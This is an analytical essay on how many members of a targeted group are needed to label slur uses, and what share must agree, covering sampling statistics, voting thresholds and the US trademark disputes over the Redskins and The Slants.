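Suppose four of six annotators call a post harmful. The estimated share of all members who would do so is 67%, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of population shares that fit the result) of 30% to 90%. The interval is this wide because random panels of six vary a great deal, so most members might still find the post harmless.

| Annotators who say "harmful" | 95% interval for all members |
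|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 34% to 100% |
| 4 of 6 | 30% to 90% |
| 6 of 9 | 35% to 88% |
| 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| 82 of 123 | 58% to 74% |

These intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples, and assume that the annotators are a random sample of members. The first row applies to datasets with two labels per post, like those of Dorn and colleagues and Kurrek and colleagues. Even when both annotators say "harmful", the result is compatible with two-thirds of members disagreeing.

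Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many members. When members are nearly evenly split, a margin of ten percentage points either way requires about 96 people, and a margin of five points requires about 384.

Few datasets come close to such numbers. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) does, with 123 people each judging the same 350 chatbot conversations. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes how it keeps the raters' demographic details and stores their votes as distributions, so that researchers can compare groups and try different ways of combining the answers. But the dataset covers chatbot safety in general, and its builders wanted a diverse crowd rather than members of one targeted group. If a fifth of the raters belonged to a particular group, each conversation would have about 25 votes from that group, and the interval would be nearly 40 points wide.

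Labelling more posts does not make up for having too few annotators. Six Black annotators gave Chance and colleagues 598 answers about whether to report outsiders who use the n-word, and 54% were "yes". If each answer had come from a different person, the margin of error would be about four points. But if each annotator applied one fixed rule to every post and the six were evenly divided, the study would have only six independent observations, and the interval for the share of Black people who favour reporting would run from 19% to 81%. The true precision depends on how far each annotator was following a general rule.

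### Choosing a gold label

For a gold label, the builder only has to find out which side of a threshold the group is on. Suppose the threshold is a simple majority and 60% of members would call a post harmful. Two random members will disagree 48% of the time, leaving a tie. Three random members will produce a majority for "harmful" if all three or exactly two say so, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The table repeats this calculation for panels of other sizes and for posts on which members agree more.

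| Members asked | 60% say "harmful" | 80% say "harmful" | 90% say "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Three members are enough for a post on which nine in ten agree. If members split 60 to 40, a panel of eleven gets the majority view wrong a quarter of the time, and two such panels would choose the same gold label only 63% of the time. Being 95% sure of the majority view would take about 65 members, or about 270 if the split were 55 to 45.

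A builder doesn't know in advance which posts are contested, but can find out while collecting labels by asking three members first, and eight more only if those three disagree. This uses about five labels on average for a post with 90% agreement, and about nine for a post where members split 60–40. However, on 6% of the 60–40 posts, the first three members will all hold the minority view and the builder will stop too soon.

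At some point, collecting more labels stops being worthwhile. If 51% of members would call a post harmful and 49% would not, a builder could need thousands of labels to find out which side is larger, and would learn almost nothing about the post from the answer.

### How reliable a panel's average is

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a single panel size for a whole dataset. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. In labelling, annotators take the place of questions. A panel's reliability is the expected correlation between its average answers and those of another panel of the same size labelling the same posts.

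Suppose annotators' answers vary partly because the posts differ, with variance V, and partly because the annotators do, with variance E. A single annotator's reliability is then r = V / (V + E). Averaging over k annotators leaves V alone but divides E by k, so the panel's reliability is R = V / (V + E/k). Writing this in terms of r gives the formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of annotators needed for a chosen R:

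k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.80, this becomes k = 4(1 − r)/r. We can use Chance and colleagues' alphas for judgments of whether a use was derogatory as rough values of r, and round k up to a whole number.

| Slur | Alpha | Members needed for 0.80 | Members asked | Reliability of that panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.33 | 9 | 9 | 0.82 |
| f-word | 0.27 | 11 | 6 | 0.69 |
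| n-word | 0.19 | 18 | 6 | 0.58 |

The b-word panel was just large enough, while the n-word panel was a third of the size it needed to be. Questions about reporting need more people. For members' posts containing the f-word or the n-word, alpha was 0.17, so the formula requires 20 people. For outsiders' uses of the n-word, alpha was below zero and the formula has no usable solution. If members disagree only about the general rule and see no difference between the posts, averaging more answers will not reveal one.

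These numbers depend on several assumptions. Krippendorff's alpha only approximates the reliability of one annotator, and the alphas are uncertain because each comes from 100 posts and a handful of people. The formula also assumes that annotators are drawn at random from the same population and that their deviations are independent. Friends from the same research network probably violate that assumption, in which case extra people add less reliability than the formula predicts. The required panel size also depends on the mix of posts. If Chance and colleagues had added 50 blatant insults and 50 obviously affectionate posts, alpha would have risen and the required panel would have shrunk, even with no change in how members judged the original posts.

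The most serious problem is that the formula counts every difference between annotators as noise, including lasting differences of opinion. If 10 of 18 members sincerely think a post is derogatory and 8 think it is not, the 8 are not making errors that a larger panel would cancel out. High reliability means that another panel would rank the posts in much the same order, but members could still disagree about every post.

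A builder could separate lasting disagreement from carelessness by asking some people the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) tests this method on simulated answers to 250 questions, comparing how often two people give different answers with how often one person changes their answer. On a post that splits members 60 to 40, two members disagree 48% of the time. If members change their answers 8% of the time when asked again a month later, then (0.48 − 0.08)/0.48, or about 83%, of the variation in the answers is lasting disagreement. Chance and colleagues collected only one answer per person to each question about a post, so their data can't be used to estimate how much of the disagreement would remain if members were asked again.

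### Comparing two classifiers

A builder who wants to know which of two classifiers better matches members' judgements can tolerate some wrong labels, because errors on individual posts partly cancel out over a whole test. With a fixed budget, the builder must choose between labelling more posts and having more members label each one. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to choosing whether to judge a restaurant by having 1,000 people eat one meal each or 20 people each try the same 50 meals.

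Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted statistical models to real ratings, including ratings of toxic comments. They then simulated answers from a large pool of people and from two classifiers, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the people and one that was slightly distorted. They calculated how much data a significance test needed to tell the two classifiers apart.

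Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many ways of scoring the classifiers. When the score was the distance between a classifier's average answer and the raters' average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. But when the score was the number of items on which one classifier came closer than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to categorical labels, such as toxic or not toxic. In each of its five datasets, at least one score could separate the classifiers with 1,000 labels or fewer, usually with more than ten raters per item. The best division of the budget again depended on the score. On a large dataset of toxic comments, accuracy against the majority vote required 2,500 labels and worked best with one rater per comment, while a score that compared the full spread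 of answers required 1,000 labels and worked best with 120 raters per comment.

At 120 raters each, 1,000 labels cover about eight comments. That may be enough to detect the simulated flaw, random noise spread over every item, but real classifiers fail on particular kinds of post. Only 1.4% of the comments that Kurrek and colleagues collected were reclaimed uses, so a random sample of eight would include no reclaimed uses about 89% of the time. A classifier that removed every reclaimed use could look perfect on such a sample. A test for slurs needs enough posts of each kind before the builder adds raters.

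*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This comparison didn't go beyond two ratings per document, so it doesn't show whether ten would give more stable rankings.

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* use new raters for each item. Real annotators usually judge many posts and apply their own level of strictness to all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled actual ratings from DICES and tracked who gave each one. With 1,000 labels in total and a score based on the spread of answers, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried. In the dataset of toxic comments,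 the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues took these batches into account, the number of labels needed for a test of accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

The number of labels needed also depends on how large a flaw the builder wants to detect. In the DICES simulation that tracked raters, the score based on the spread of answers required 1,000 labels when 30% of the weaker classifier's answers were corrupted, and 2,500 when 20% were. For accuracy, even 50,000 labels were not enough. With a thousand labels, a builder may therefore detect a bad classifier but miss a modest difference between two good ones.

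Homan and colleagues cite work by Lin, Mausam and Weld, who suggest that a classifier's training data benefits more from extra items with one label each than from extra labels on the same items. A builder could therefore collect one or two labels for each training post and reserve large panels for a smaller test set. Single labels would still bias the classifier if the people who gave them differed systematically from other members.

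### Finding enough members

Only 39% of Chance and colleagues' volunteers finished the task. At that rate, getting 18 Black annotators would take about 47 volunteers, and getting 96 would take about 250. The $45 gift card for labelling 100 posts is equivalent to $13.50 an hour if each post took two minutes. Paying 18 finishers would cost $810 and paying 96 would cost $4,320, so money was probably a smaller obstacle than finding people willing to do the work.

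The cost becomes serious for larger datasets. Kurrek and colleagues labelled 40,000 comments. Having 18 members label each of that many comments would take 720,000 labels. If each person labelled 100 comments, the builder would need 7,200 members and $324,000 at the same rate of pay.

For some slurs, there may not be enough group members to label them. A small community needs a somewhat smaller sample, but to estimate a share to within ten points in a community of 200, a builder would still need about 65 people, nearly a third of its members. Defining membership more narrowly makes the problem worse. Only one of Dorn and colleagues' annotators reported identifying with the slur for transgender people, so a panel of only such people would have been much harder to fill.

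Labelling also exposes members to abuse aimed at people like them. Chance and colleagues gave annotators around two weeks for the task, encouraged them to take breaks and look after their mental health, and let them withdraw at any time. Such measures may make the work easier to bear, but each extra label still requires another member to read the post. If 18 annotators instead of six each labelled 100 posts containing a slur, there would be 1,800 readings instead of 600. Distress may explain why some of the 33 volunteers who did not finish dropped out, though the length of the task could also have been a reason.

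If the people who drop out would have answered differently from those who stay, a larger panel does not correct the bias. Suppose 60% of all members would call a post harmful, but only 45% of those willing to finish the task would. A panel of three such volunteers has a 43% chance of reaching the whole group's majority view. That chance falls to 37% with eleven volunteers and 16% with 101, because a larger panel is more likely to match the majority view among volunteers. Homan and colleagues warn that their significance tests have the same limitation, since they account for chance in who is sampled but not for bias.

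A builder short of volunteers can therefore often improve the labels more by recruiting different kinds of members than by adding people from the same network. Shorter tasks, higher pay and recruitment outside universities might bring in members who would otherwise never answer. The builder could also ask people who drop out to label two or three posts before they leave, which would give some idea of whether they judge differently from those who stay.

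### Language models as stand-ins

A language model could answer thousands of questions cheaply and spare members much of the reading. A builder might describe a different member of the targeted group in each prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. Whether this could work depends partly on why the builder wanted members' answers. If members have a right to decide what others may call them, a model can't exercise that right for them. If the concern is harm, the model can at best predict who would be hurt. A model's answers could in principle be as good as members' answers only if their purpose is to provide evidence about what a post means.

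The results so far are discouraging but indirect. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that a stranger's demographic details barely improved Llama 3 8B's predictions, and Veloso and colleagues (2025) found that o3-mini missed a piece of transgender slang. Dorn and colleagues found that language models given information about a post's author did worst on posts that showed signs of being written by a member.

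Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, and probably know more slang. But none of the studies tested whether a model asked to play many different members gives the same spread of answers as a large panel of real ones, which is what a builder most needs to know. A model could match the majority on most posts and still leave out the minority who object.

Asking the model more times would not help much, because the simulated members all come from it and are likely to share its mistakes. If the errors of any two simulated members have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred of them carry about as much information as 1.1 independent people (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9)).

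A safer use of the model is to combine it with a smaller number of real members. Suppose a builder wants to know what share of members' answers would be "harmful" across a large collection of posts. The model labels every post, members label a random subset, and the builder uses the difference between the two on that subset to correct the model's overall share. The best such correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the model's answers and members' answers. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.8 saves 64%. The saving applies to estimating the overall share, not to labeling any one post, and the correction will be wrong if the members who supply it are unrepresentative.

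## What share of members must agree

Asking more members gives a more precise estimate of the share who call a post harmful, but the builder still has to decide whether a share of, say, 40% is enough to record the post as harmful. That decision depends on what the share is supposed to measure and on whether it is worse to record a harmless post as harmful or to miss a harmful one.

### Five rules and one post

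Suppose six gay men read a post that says "only a [f-word] would bring quiche to a football match". Two of them consider it harmful if a gay man wrote it, and five do if a straight man wrote it. The sixth assumes that the straight writer is teasing a gay friend who will laugh.

| The post counts as harmful if | Gay author (2 of 6) | Straight author (5 of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| any one member says so | Harmful | Harmful |
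| at least a quarter say so | Harmful | Harmful |
| more than half say so | Not harmful | Harmful |
| at least three-quarters say so | Not harmful | Harmful |
| everyone says so | Not harmful | Not harmful |

The six men clearly think the author matters, but under three of the five rules the gold label is the same for both authors. Whoever made the joke, a classifier trained on "any one" labels would learn to remove it, and one trained on unanimous labels would learn to leave it up.

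A larger panel is more likely to include somebody who objects and less likely to be unanimous, so panel size affects both the "any one" and "everyone" rules. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) relabelled 100 posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the posts, but all five agreed on only 56%. A builder who uses either rule should therefore also set a fixed panel size.

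### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains the method, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives a short derivation. Let p be the probability that a use is harmful, R the loss from removing a harmless post, and M the loss from missing a harmful one.

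Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)R. Leaving the post up is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Removal is at least as good when

(1 − p)R ≤ pM

Adding pR to both sides gives R ≤ p(R + M), and therefore

p ≥ R / (R + M)

If a wrongful removal is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and if a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, it is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. A threshold of one half is right only when the two mistakes are equally bad. Elkan points out that it can be rational to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate because the loss from fraud would be so large.

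If we treat the share of members who call a post derogatory as the probability p that it is, p for the quiche joke is 0.33 with a gay author and 0.83 with a straight one. The platform should remove only the straight man's post at a threshold of 0.75, and both posts at 0.25. When a platform doesn't know who wrote a post, as is often the case, it has to average the two figures. If the author is equally likely to be gay or straight, p is 0.58, and the platform should remove the joke at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

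How bad a mistake is also depends on what happens to a post labeled "harmful." If the label only sends the post to a human moderator, a wrong label wastes a few minutes of the moderator's time. If missing a harmful post is nine times as bad as that, the threshold is 0.1, and one vote out of six is enough. Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, similarly consider the "any one" rule risky for software that removes posts but useful for software that alerts moderators.

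Elkan warns that people easily miscount losses by measuring them from different starting points. For example, a builder might count losing a harmless post as a harm of removing it and keeping the post as a benefit of leaving it up, which counts the same loss twice. If the two mistakes are equally bad, this double counting raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3.

A bigger difficulty is that the share of members who call a use harmful may differ from the probability that it is harmful. Suppose members judge independently, each is right 80% of the time, and half of all posts are harmful. If four of six members call a post harmful, the odds that it is harmful are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, although only 67% of the members called it harmful. If two of the six call it harmful, the probability is 6%. With annotators this accurate, the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 lead to different labels only when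 the panel of six splits evenly.

The raw share of votes is the right number to use only if about two-thirds of the posts that get two-thirds of the votes are harmful, and likewise for other shares. Chance and colleagues call the share of annotators who would report a post its "observed probability" of being flagged as hate speech. This share estimates how likely a member is to report the post, not how likely that member is to be right.

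### When the share measures injury

A builder who asks members because they bear the harm should treat the share as the fraction of members whom the post would hurt. Suppose that 1,000 members see a post, and that removing it does as much harm to its author as the post does to 50 hurt readers combined. If nobody else loses anything, removal does more good than harm once the post hurts more than 50 readers, or 5%. With an audience of 100, the threshold would be 50%. With 20, removal would do more harm than good even if the post hurt everyone. No single share is right for every post, because the same share of a larger audience means more people hurt, while the author's loss stays the same.

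Readers whom the post does not hurt may also lose something from its removal, since a reclaimed use can be a source of fellowship for them too. If each of them loses a tenth as much as a hurt reader suffers from the post, the threshold for 1,000 readers rises from 5% to about 14%. If they lose as much as hurt readers suffer, it rises to just over half. A minority can therefore be enough when being hurt by a post is much worse than missing out on it, which is plausible for many slurs. A builder who relies on this argument should also ask members how badly a post hurts them, since a yes-or-no label does not record that.

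If the builder instead asks members because the group has a right to decide, their answers are votes, and neither calculation applies. A simple majority gives the two sides equal weight. Requiring three-quarters to call a use harmful makes "acceptable" the default, and the builder would have to justify that default.

### What Condorcet's jury theorem adds

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support using large panels and majority votes. Suppose one of two answers is correct, voters judge independently, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

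The same arithmetic gives the chance that a panel matches the majority view of a group split 60 to 40. In that group, a large panel shows the builder only what most members think, whereas under Condorcet's conditions the majority view is also probably correct. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-member panel is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem applies only if there is a fact for members to be right about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this fact must not depend on the vote. If a use becomes derogatory because members declare it so, the panel cannot be right or wrong. The entry does allow for facts that a society creates, as long as they exist before the vote. How gay men already tend to take a certain kind of joke is such a fact, so "How would most gay men take this post?" has a correct answer,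 even if "Should gay men put up with it?" does not. "Is this harmful?" could mean either, so members who understand it differently are voting on different questions.

Members must also be more likely than not to get the fact right. They may meet this condition for open insults but not for coded ones. If only 40% of members recognise a coded insult, a larger panel is more likely to label it harmless.

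Independence is hard to achieve, even if annotators never speak to each other. They all read the same line with the same context missing, and many come from the same networks. Builders can make this worse by checking annotators against the consensus. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of community-based moderation, found that contributors with minority views moved towards the majority over time, apparently because they anticipated the outcome. If a builder drops annotators who disagree too often, the others have a reason to guess what the panel will say.

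Suppose that for nine posts in ten, 80% of members give the right label. The tenth post is misleading without the rest of the conversation, and only 30% get it right. One member is right about 75% of posts overall. A very large panel is right about 90%, because it gets nearly all the clear posts right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. To improve on that, the builder would have to show members the conversation.

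### Cut-offs in existing datasets

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority vote as the standard way to resolve disagreement. Arhin and colleagues compare the rules of three well-known English datasets. The table lists these alongside Leite and colleagues' dataset of Brazilian tweets.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators per text | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
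| HateXplain | 20,148 | 3 | Majority |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | Varies | Majority |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.8 million | 3 to 4,936 | Records the share who say "toxic" |
| ToLD-Br (Brazilian tweets) | 21,000 | 3 | Any one annotator |

For their own comparison, Arhin and colleagues counted Jigsaw comments as offensive if at least half of annotators had flagged them. Veloso and colleagues also used majority labels for the 790 examples in their test of harmful speech detection. These thresholds usually rest on custom. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI systems, keeps every harm that at least half of annotators select, and justifies this as common practice. If no harm reaches half, it keeps the one with the most votes, so a minority can still decide the label. "At least half" and "more than half" give different results when a panel ties. If members are evenly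 split over a post, a random panel of six will tie 31% of the time.

Leite and colleagues justify their rule by saying that a post that makes anyone uncomfortable should count as toxic to some degree. They also published counts under stricter rules. With one vote required, 9,255 of the 21,000 tweets (44%) count as toxic. With two, about 4,400 do, and with all three, 1,490 (7%) do. For racism, the count falls from 138 tweets to 33 and then to 6.

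Even the "any one" rule protects a group only if its members are on the panel. Five of the 42 annotators of these tweets were Black. If the team assigned tweets at random, about two-thirds of the tweets had no Black annotator who could object.

The Jigsaw dataset has a different problem, because its shares come from panels of very different sizes. Arhin and colleagues imagine one comment that one of three people labels "toxic" and another that 100 of 1,000 people do. The first scores 0.33 and the second 0.10, so the first looks more than three times as toxic, but its score rests on one person's opinion. Using the same kind of interval as before, the first result is compatible with 6% to 79% of people calling the comment toxic, and the second with 8% to 12%. If only three people had labelled the second comment, it would have scored 0.33 or more about 27% of the time. A builder can avoid this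 problem by using panels of equal size, or by recording the number of votes along with the share.

A cut-off for agreement is also less precise than it looks because each annotator has their own threshold for what counts as hateful. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and they think annotators draw that line in different places. One annotator helped to label 28% of the posts, according to Arhin and colleagues, so that person's threshold could have decided many two-to-one votes.

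### Minorities within the targeted group

Under a majority rule, other members can outvote the people a slur names, even when the builder asks only members. Suppose an LGBTQ+ panel judges a post containing a slur for transgender people. Transgender people make up 10% of the panel, and 90% of them call the post harmful, but only 30% of the others do. Overall, 36% of the panel call it harmful, so under a majority rule the post is acceptable. At these rates, transgender people would have to make up more than a third of the panel to change the result.

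Fleisig, Abebe and Klein address this problem in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) with a model that predicts whom a statement targets and how members of that group would rate it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes modeling each demographic group's labels separately, which can identify texts that one group considers harmful but a majority vote would pass. Both methods can show a builder where the majority may be wrong, but the builder still has to decide when a smaller group's view should prevail.

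Simulations in *Whose Judgments Count* (Chen and Lee, 2026) suggest that proportional representation isn't enough to protect groups equally. They used 16,221 Americans' judgements about whether platforms should remove comments to estimate how much of the toxicity each group perceived would be removed by differently composed teams of moderators. When one randomly chosen moderator decided each case, lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than other users until they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five moderators decided, that threshold rose to about 70%. Under the same majority rule, Black users were less protected than white users until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

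The pattern also held when any one of five moderators could have a comment removed. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of the votes for these multi-person rules, because respondents had not rated every comment. The comments covered all kinds of subjects, so the percentages may not apply to slurs. But a smaller group within a panel of members is in much the same position as gay users in a panel of the general public.

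*Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of misleading content, suggests that a platform act only if a majority of the group at risk and at least 25% of the whole population want it to. In the example above, the post containing the transgender slur would meet both conditions and be removed. But a panel of six people drawn at random from everyone in that example would have no transgender member 53% of the time, and if it had only one, that person's vote alone would decide the majority for the group at risk. The builder would need to recruit enough transgender annotators for a majority of them to be meaningful.

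Letting any one member's objection decide would be a simpler way to protect small subgroups, but it would silence members who reclaim the word. If about 7% of members reject every reclaimed use, as in Marra and colleagues' Italian survey, a random panel of 18 will include at least one such person 73% of the time. If that person called every use harmful, the dataset would contain no reclaimed uses labeled acceptable, whatever the other 17 members thought. Members who value the word also could not use this veto to keep a post up.

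Separate thresholds for subgroups would not settle this dispute, because people who reject reclamation may belong to the same subgroups as people who practise it. A possible compromise is to label a use harmful when a fixed minority of the panel objects. American trademark tribunals have similarly asked whether a "substantial composite" of a group objects. If a builder set the threshold at a quarter of an 18-person panel, five people would have to call a use harmful. Fewer than 1% of random panels would contain five people who reject all reclaimed uses, so those members could rarely decide the label alone. But a subgroup that made up 10% of the panel could not reach the threshold without others' support, even if all its members found the post harmful.

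## Tests used by trademark tribunals, police and platforms

Trademark tribunals, police forces and social media companies have also had to decide whose opinion determines whether a word is derogatory, and how many of those people must agree. Their thresholds vary widely. American trademark judges once cancelled a football team's registrations because about 30% of the group it was named after objected. British police have recorded incidents as racist because a single person, of any background, thought they were. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its staff draw up lists of slurs without counting votes.

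### A "substantial composite" of the group

Until 2017, American law barred the registration of trademarks that "may disparage" people or bring them into contempt. An owner who lost a registration lost some legal protection but could keep using the name. In disputed cases, judges on the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US Patent and Trademark Office, first decided what the word meant when used on the owner's goods, then whether that meaning might disparage the people it referred to. They took the type of goods into account but not the owner's intentions. In *Pro-Football, Inc. v. Harjo*, the federal judge Kollar-Kotelly (2003) cites a 1951 refusal to register "Dough-Boy", a nickname for American soldiers in the First World War, for a product against venereal disease.

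In the second step, the judges considered the views of the targeted group, not those of the general public. Administrative judge Kuhlke (2014) explains in *Blackhorse v. Pro-Football, Inc.* that it was enough for a "substantial composite" of the group to find the mark disparaging, even if they were not a majority. The law gave no percentage, and what counted as substantial was a question of fact for each trial.

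### Two cases about one football team

The rule was hardest to apply to the name of the Washington Redskins, a professional football team. Between 1967 and 1990, the team registered six trademarks containing the word "Redskins" or a variant of it. In 1992, Suzan Harjo and six other Native Americans asked the board to cancel them. Because the law required trademarks to be judged as of their registration dates, they had to show what Native Americans had thought of the word up to 25 years earlier.

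Their main evidence of members' views was a 1996 telephone survey by the marketing researcher Ivan Ross. Interviewers read out terms such as "Native American", "Brave", "Squaw" and "Redskin", in varying order, and asked whether people would be offended to hear each one used for an American Indian person. For "Redskin", the team's name, 131 of 358 Native Americans (36.6%) said yes, as did 46.2% of 301 adults from the general public. Outsiders were stricter than members, as Suvarna and colleagues later found with posts about several other groups.

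The board accepted 36.6% as a substantial composite and ordered the cancellation in 1999. It also reasoned that, since many Americans thought the word derogatory, many Native Americans probably did too. Kollar-Kotelly reversed the decision in 2003, noting that the survey showed the two groups' views differed. The survey also measured opinion in 1996 rather than at the dates of registration, and tested the word as a term for people rather than as a team name.

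Kollar-Kotelly added in a footnote that 36.6% was not even a majority and was hard to call a substantial composite "in the context of this case". She did not say there what share would have been enough. The main problem with the survey was that Ross's Native American respondents came from only twelve states and fewer than half of the people contacted had responded. Kollar-Kotelly faulted the board for treating the respondents as representative without answering the objections of the team's survey expert. The sample size mattered less, since a random sample of 358 would put the true share between about 32% and 42%.

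Kollar-Kotelly also ruled that Harjo and the others had waited too long to complain. A higher court eventually upheld the judgment on that ground, without deciding whether the name was disparaging. It had said earlier that the delay counted only from a complainant's eighteenth birthday, so younger people could still bring a case. Amanda Blackhorse and four other Native Americans, who had turned 18 between 2000 and 2005, did so with mostly the same evidence as Harjo.

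In June 2014 the board cancelled the registrations again, by two votes to one. This time it set Ross's survey aside. Kuhlke, writing for the majority, relied mainly on a 1993 resolution of the National Congress of American Indians, an organisation of tribes and individuals. The resolution called the team's name a racist term that had always been offensive. The organisation's president had made the same complaint to the team's owner in person in 1972.

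Kuhlke used the organisation's size to estimate what share of Native Americans the resolution represented. Newspapers reported that the organisation had about 300,000 members in 1972, or 38% of the roughly 793,000 Native Americans at the time. In 1993, about 150 of the roughly 500 tribes recognised by the government belonged to it, or 30%. Kuhlke concluded that at least about 30% of Native Americans had found the name disparaging at every relevant date, and wrote that "thirty percent is without doubt a substantial composite". Otherwise, Kuhlke reasoned, the law would allow a trademark to disparage one in three Native Americans, or some 626,000 people in 1990.

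These figures measure how many people an objecting organisation represented, not how many objected. Delegates voted on behalf of their tribes, and a third of the member tribes made a quorum. Delegates from 50 tribes, a tenth of all recognised tribes, could therefore have passed the resolution, and nobody had polled the tribes' members. Many people outside the organisation may also have objected. The share who objected could have been well above or well below 30%.

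If members' authority comes from self-determination, the resolution is better evidence than a survey, because the delegates had been chosen to act for their tribes, while survey respondents speak only for themselves. But on that view it is odd to treat 30% as enough, because a body that represents a third of a people cannot decide for all of it.

The dissenting judge, Bergsman, called the membership figures "a house of cards", but did not claim that the name was harmless. The organisation's director testified that she did not know how many members it had in 1993, and had found no minutes or record of who attended or whether there was a quorum. The figure of 300,000 came from a newspaper article that gave no source. Bergsman was equally unimpressed by the dictionaries that the majority cited as showing a trend towards marking the word as offensive, since only two of them had done so by 1978.

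The team cited a resolution in favour of the name by a council of five Oklahoma tribes, letters of support from several chiefs, and a high school on a Navajo reservation that used the name for its own teams. Kuhlke accepted that Native Americans disagreed but held that once a substantial composite objected, the approval of others could not save the mark. The rule therefore gave any sufficiently large minority a veto. The team argued that only a majority should count as substantial, and Kuhlke answered that this would make it acceptable to disparage up to 49% of a people.

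One protester in the record, Ron Aquilar, led the Washington chapter of the National Indian Youth Council. He had told the team that it did not matter whether the word insulted ten Native Americans or ten thousand.

On appeal, Pro-Football, Inc. (2015), the company that owned the team, again denied that its critics represented a substantial composite. The district judge, Lee (2015), upheld the board's decision in *Pro-Football, Inc. v. Blackhorse* and ordered the cancellation to go ahead. Applying the same legal test, one judge had found 36.6% in a survey too little, while another had upheld a decision based on an estimated 30%.

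### A band that reclaimed a slur

The rule ended because of Simon Tam, a member of the group it was protecting. He had named his Asian American rock band The Slants to reclaim an insult about the shape of Asian people's eyes. Ramsoomair (2019), in *Uneven Epithets*, quotes him as saying that he wanted to turn it into "a point of pride". The trademark office refused his application to register the name.

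According to an edited version of the Supreme Court's opinion from Princeton University, the examiner found that the name would offend a substantial composite of the group. The examiner had no survey or resolution, and cited dictionaries, a cancelled performance, and "several bloggers and commenters" who disliked the name. This is far weaker evidence than either side produced about the football team. A few online commenters don't show what millions of people think, and they are probably more annoyed than average.

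Midpage's summary of *Matal v. Tam* notes that an applicant's intentions and membership of the group were not decisive under the trademark office's test. The office considered how the group would take the word, but not whether its members would react differently if an Asian American band used it rather than a stranger. Dorn and colleagues found that most of their annotators' answers changed depending on who used the word.

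Tam won in June 2017, when Alito (2017), in *Matal v Tam*, held for a unanimous Supreme Court that the ban on disparaging trademarks violated the right to free speech. The Court did not decide whether the band's name was disparaging, according to JD Supra's *In Victory for The Slants, U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Lanham Act's Disparagement*. The ruling also helped the football team. An appeals court set aside Lee's judgment against it in January 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Pro-Football, Inc. v. Blackhorse*. No higher court ever ruled on whether 30% of a group was enough.

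### Who counted as Native American in the polls

While the lawyers argued about how Native Americans viewed the team's name in 1967, pollsters asked them what they thought of it now. The share who objected ranged from almost none to nearly half, depending on the poll.

| Survey | Native Americans asked | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, 1996 | 358 | Offended if the word is used for an American Indian person? | 37% offended |
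| Annenberg, 2004 | 768 | Is the team's name offensive, or does it not bother you? | 9% offended |
| *Washington Post*, 2016 | 504 | The same question | 9% offended |
| Web survey, 2019 | 500 | Offended by the team's name? | 68% not offended |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | 1,021 | How far do you agree that the name is offensive? | 49% agreed |

During a long telephone survey about the 2004 election, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people who identified themselves as Native American whether the Washington Redskins' name bothered them. The *Washington Post* repeated the question in a 2016 phone poll, which had a margin of error of 5.5 points and used what The Western Journal (2020) describes as a random national sample. In both polls, nine in ten respondents said the name did not bother them. Washingtonian (2020) reports that the team's owner, Dan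 Snyder, and other owners used the 2016 result to defend their teams' names and mascots.

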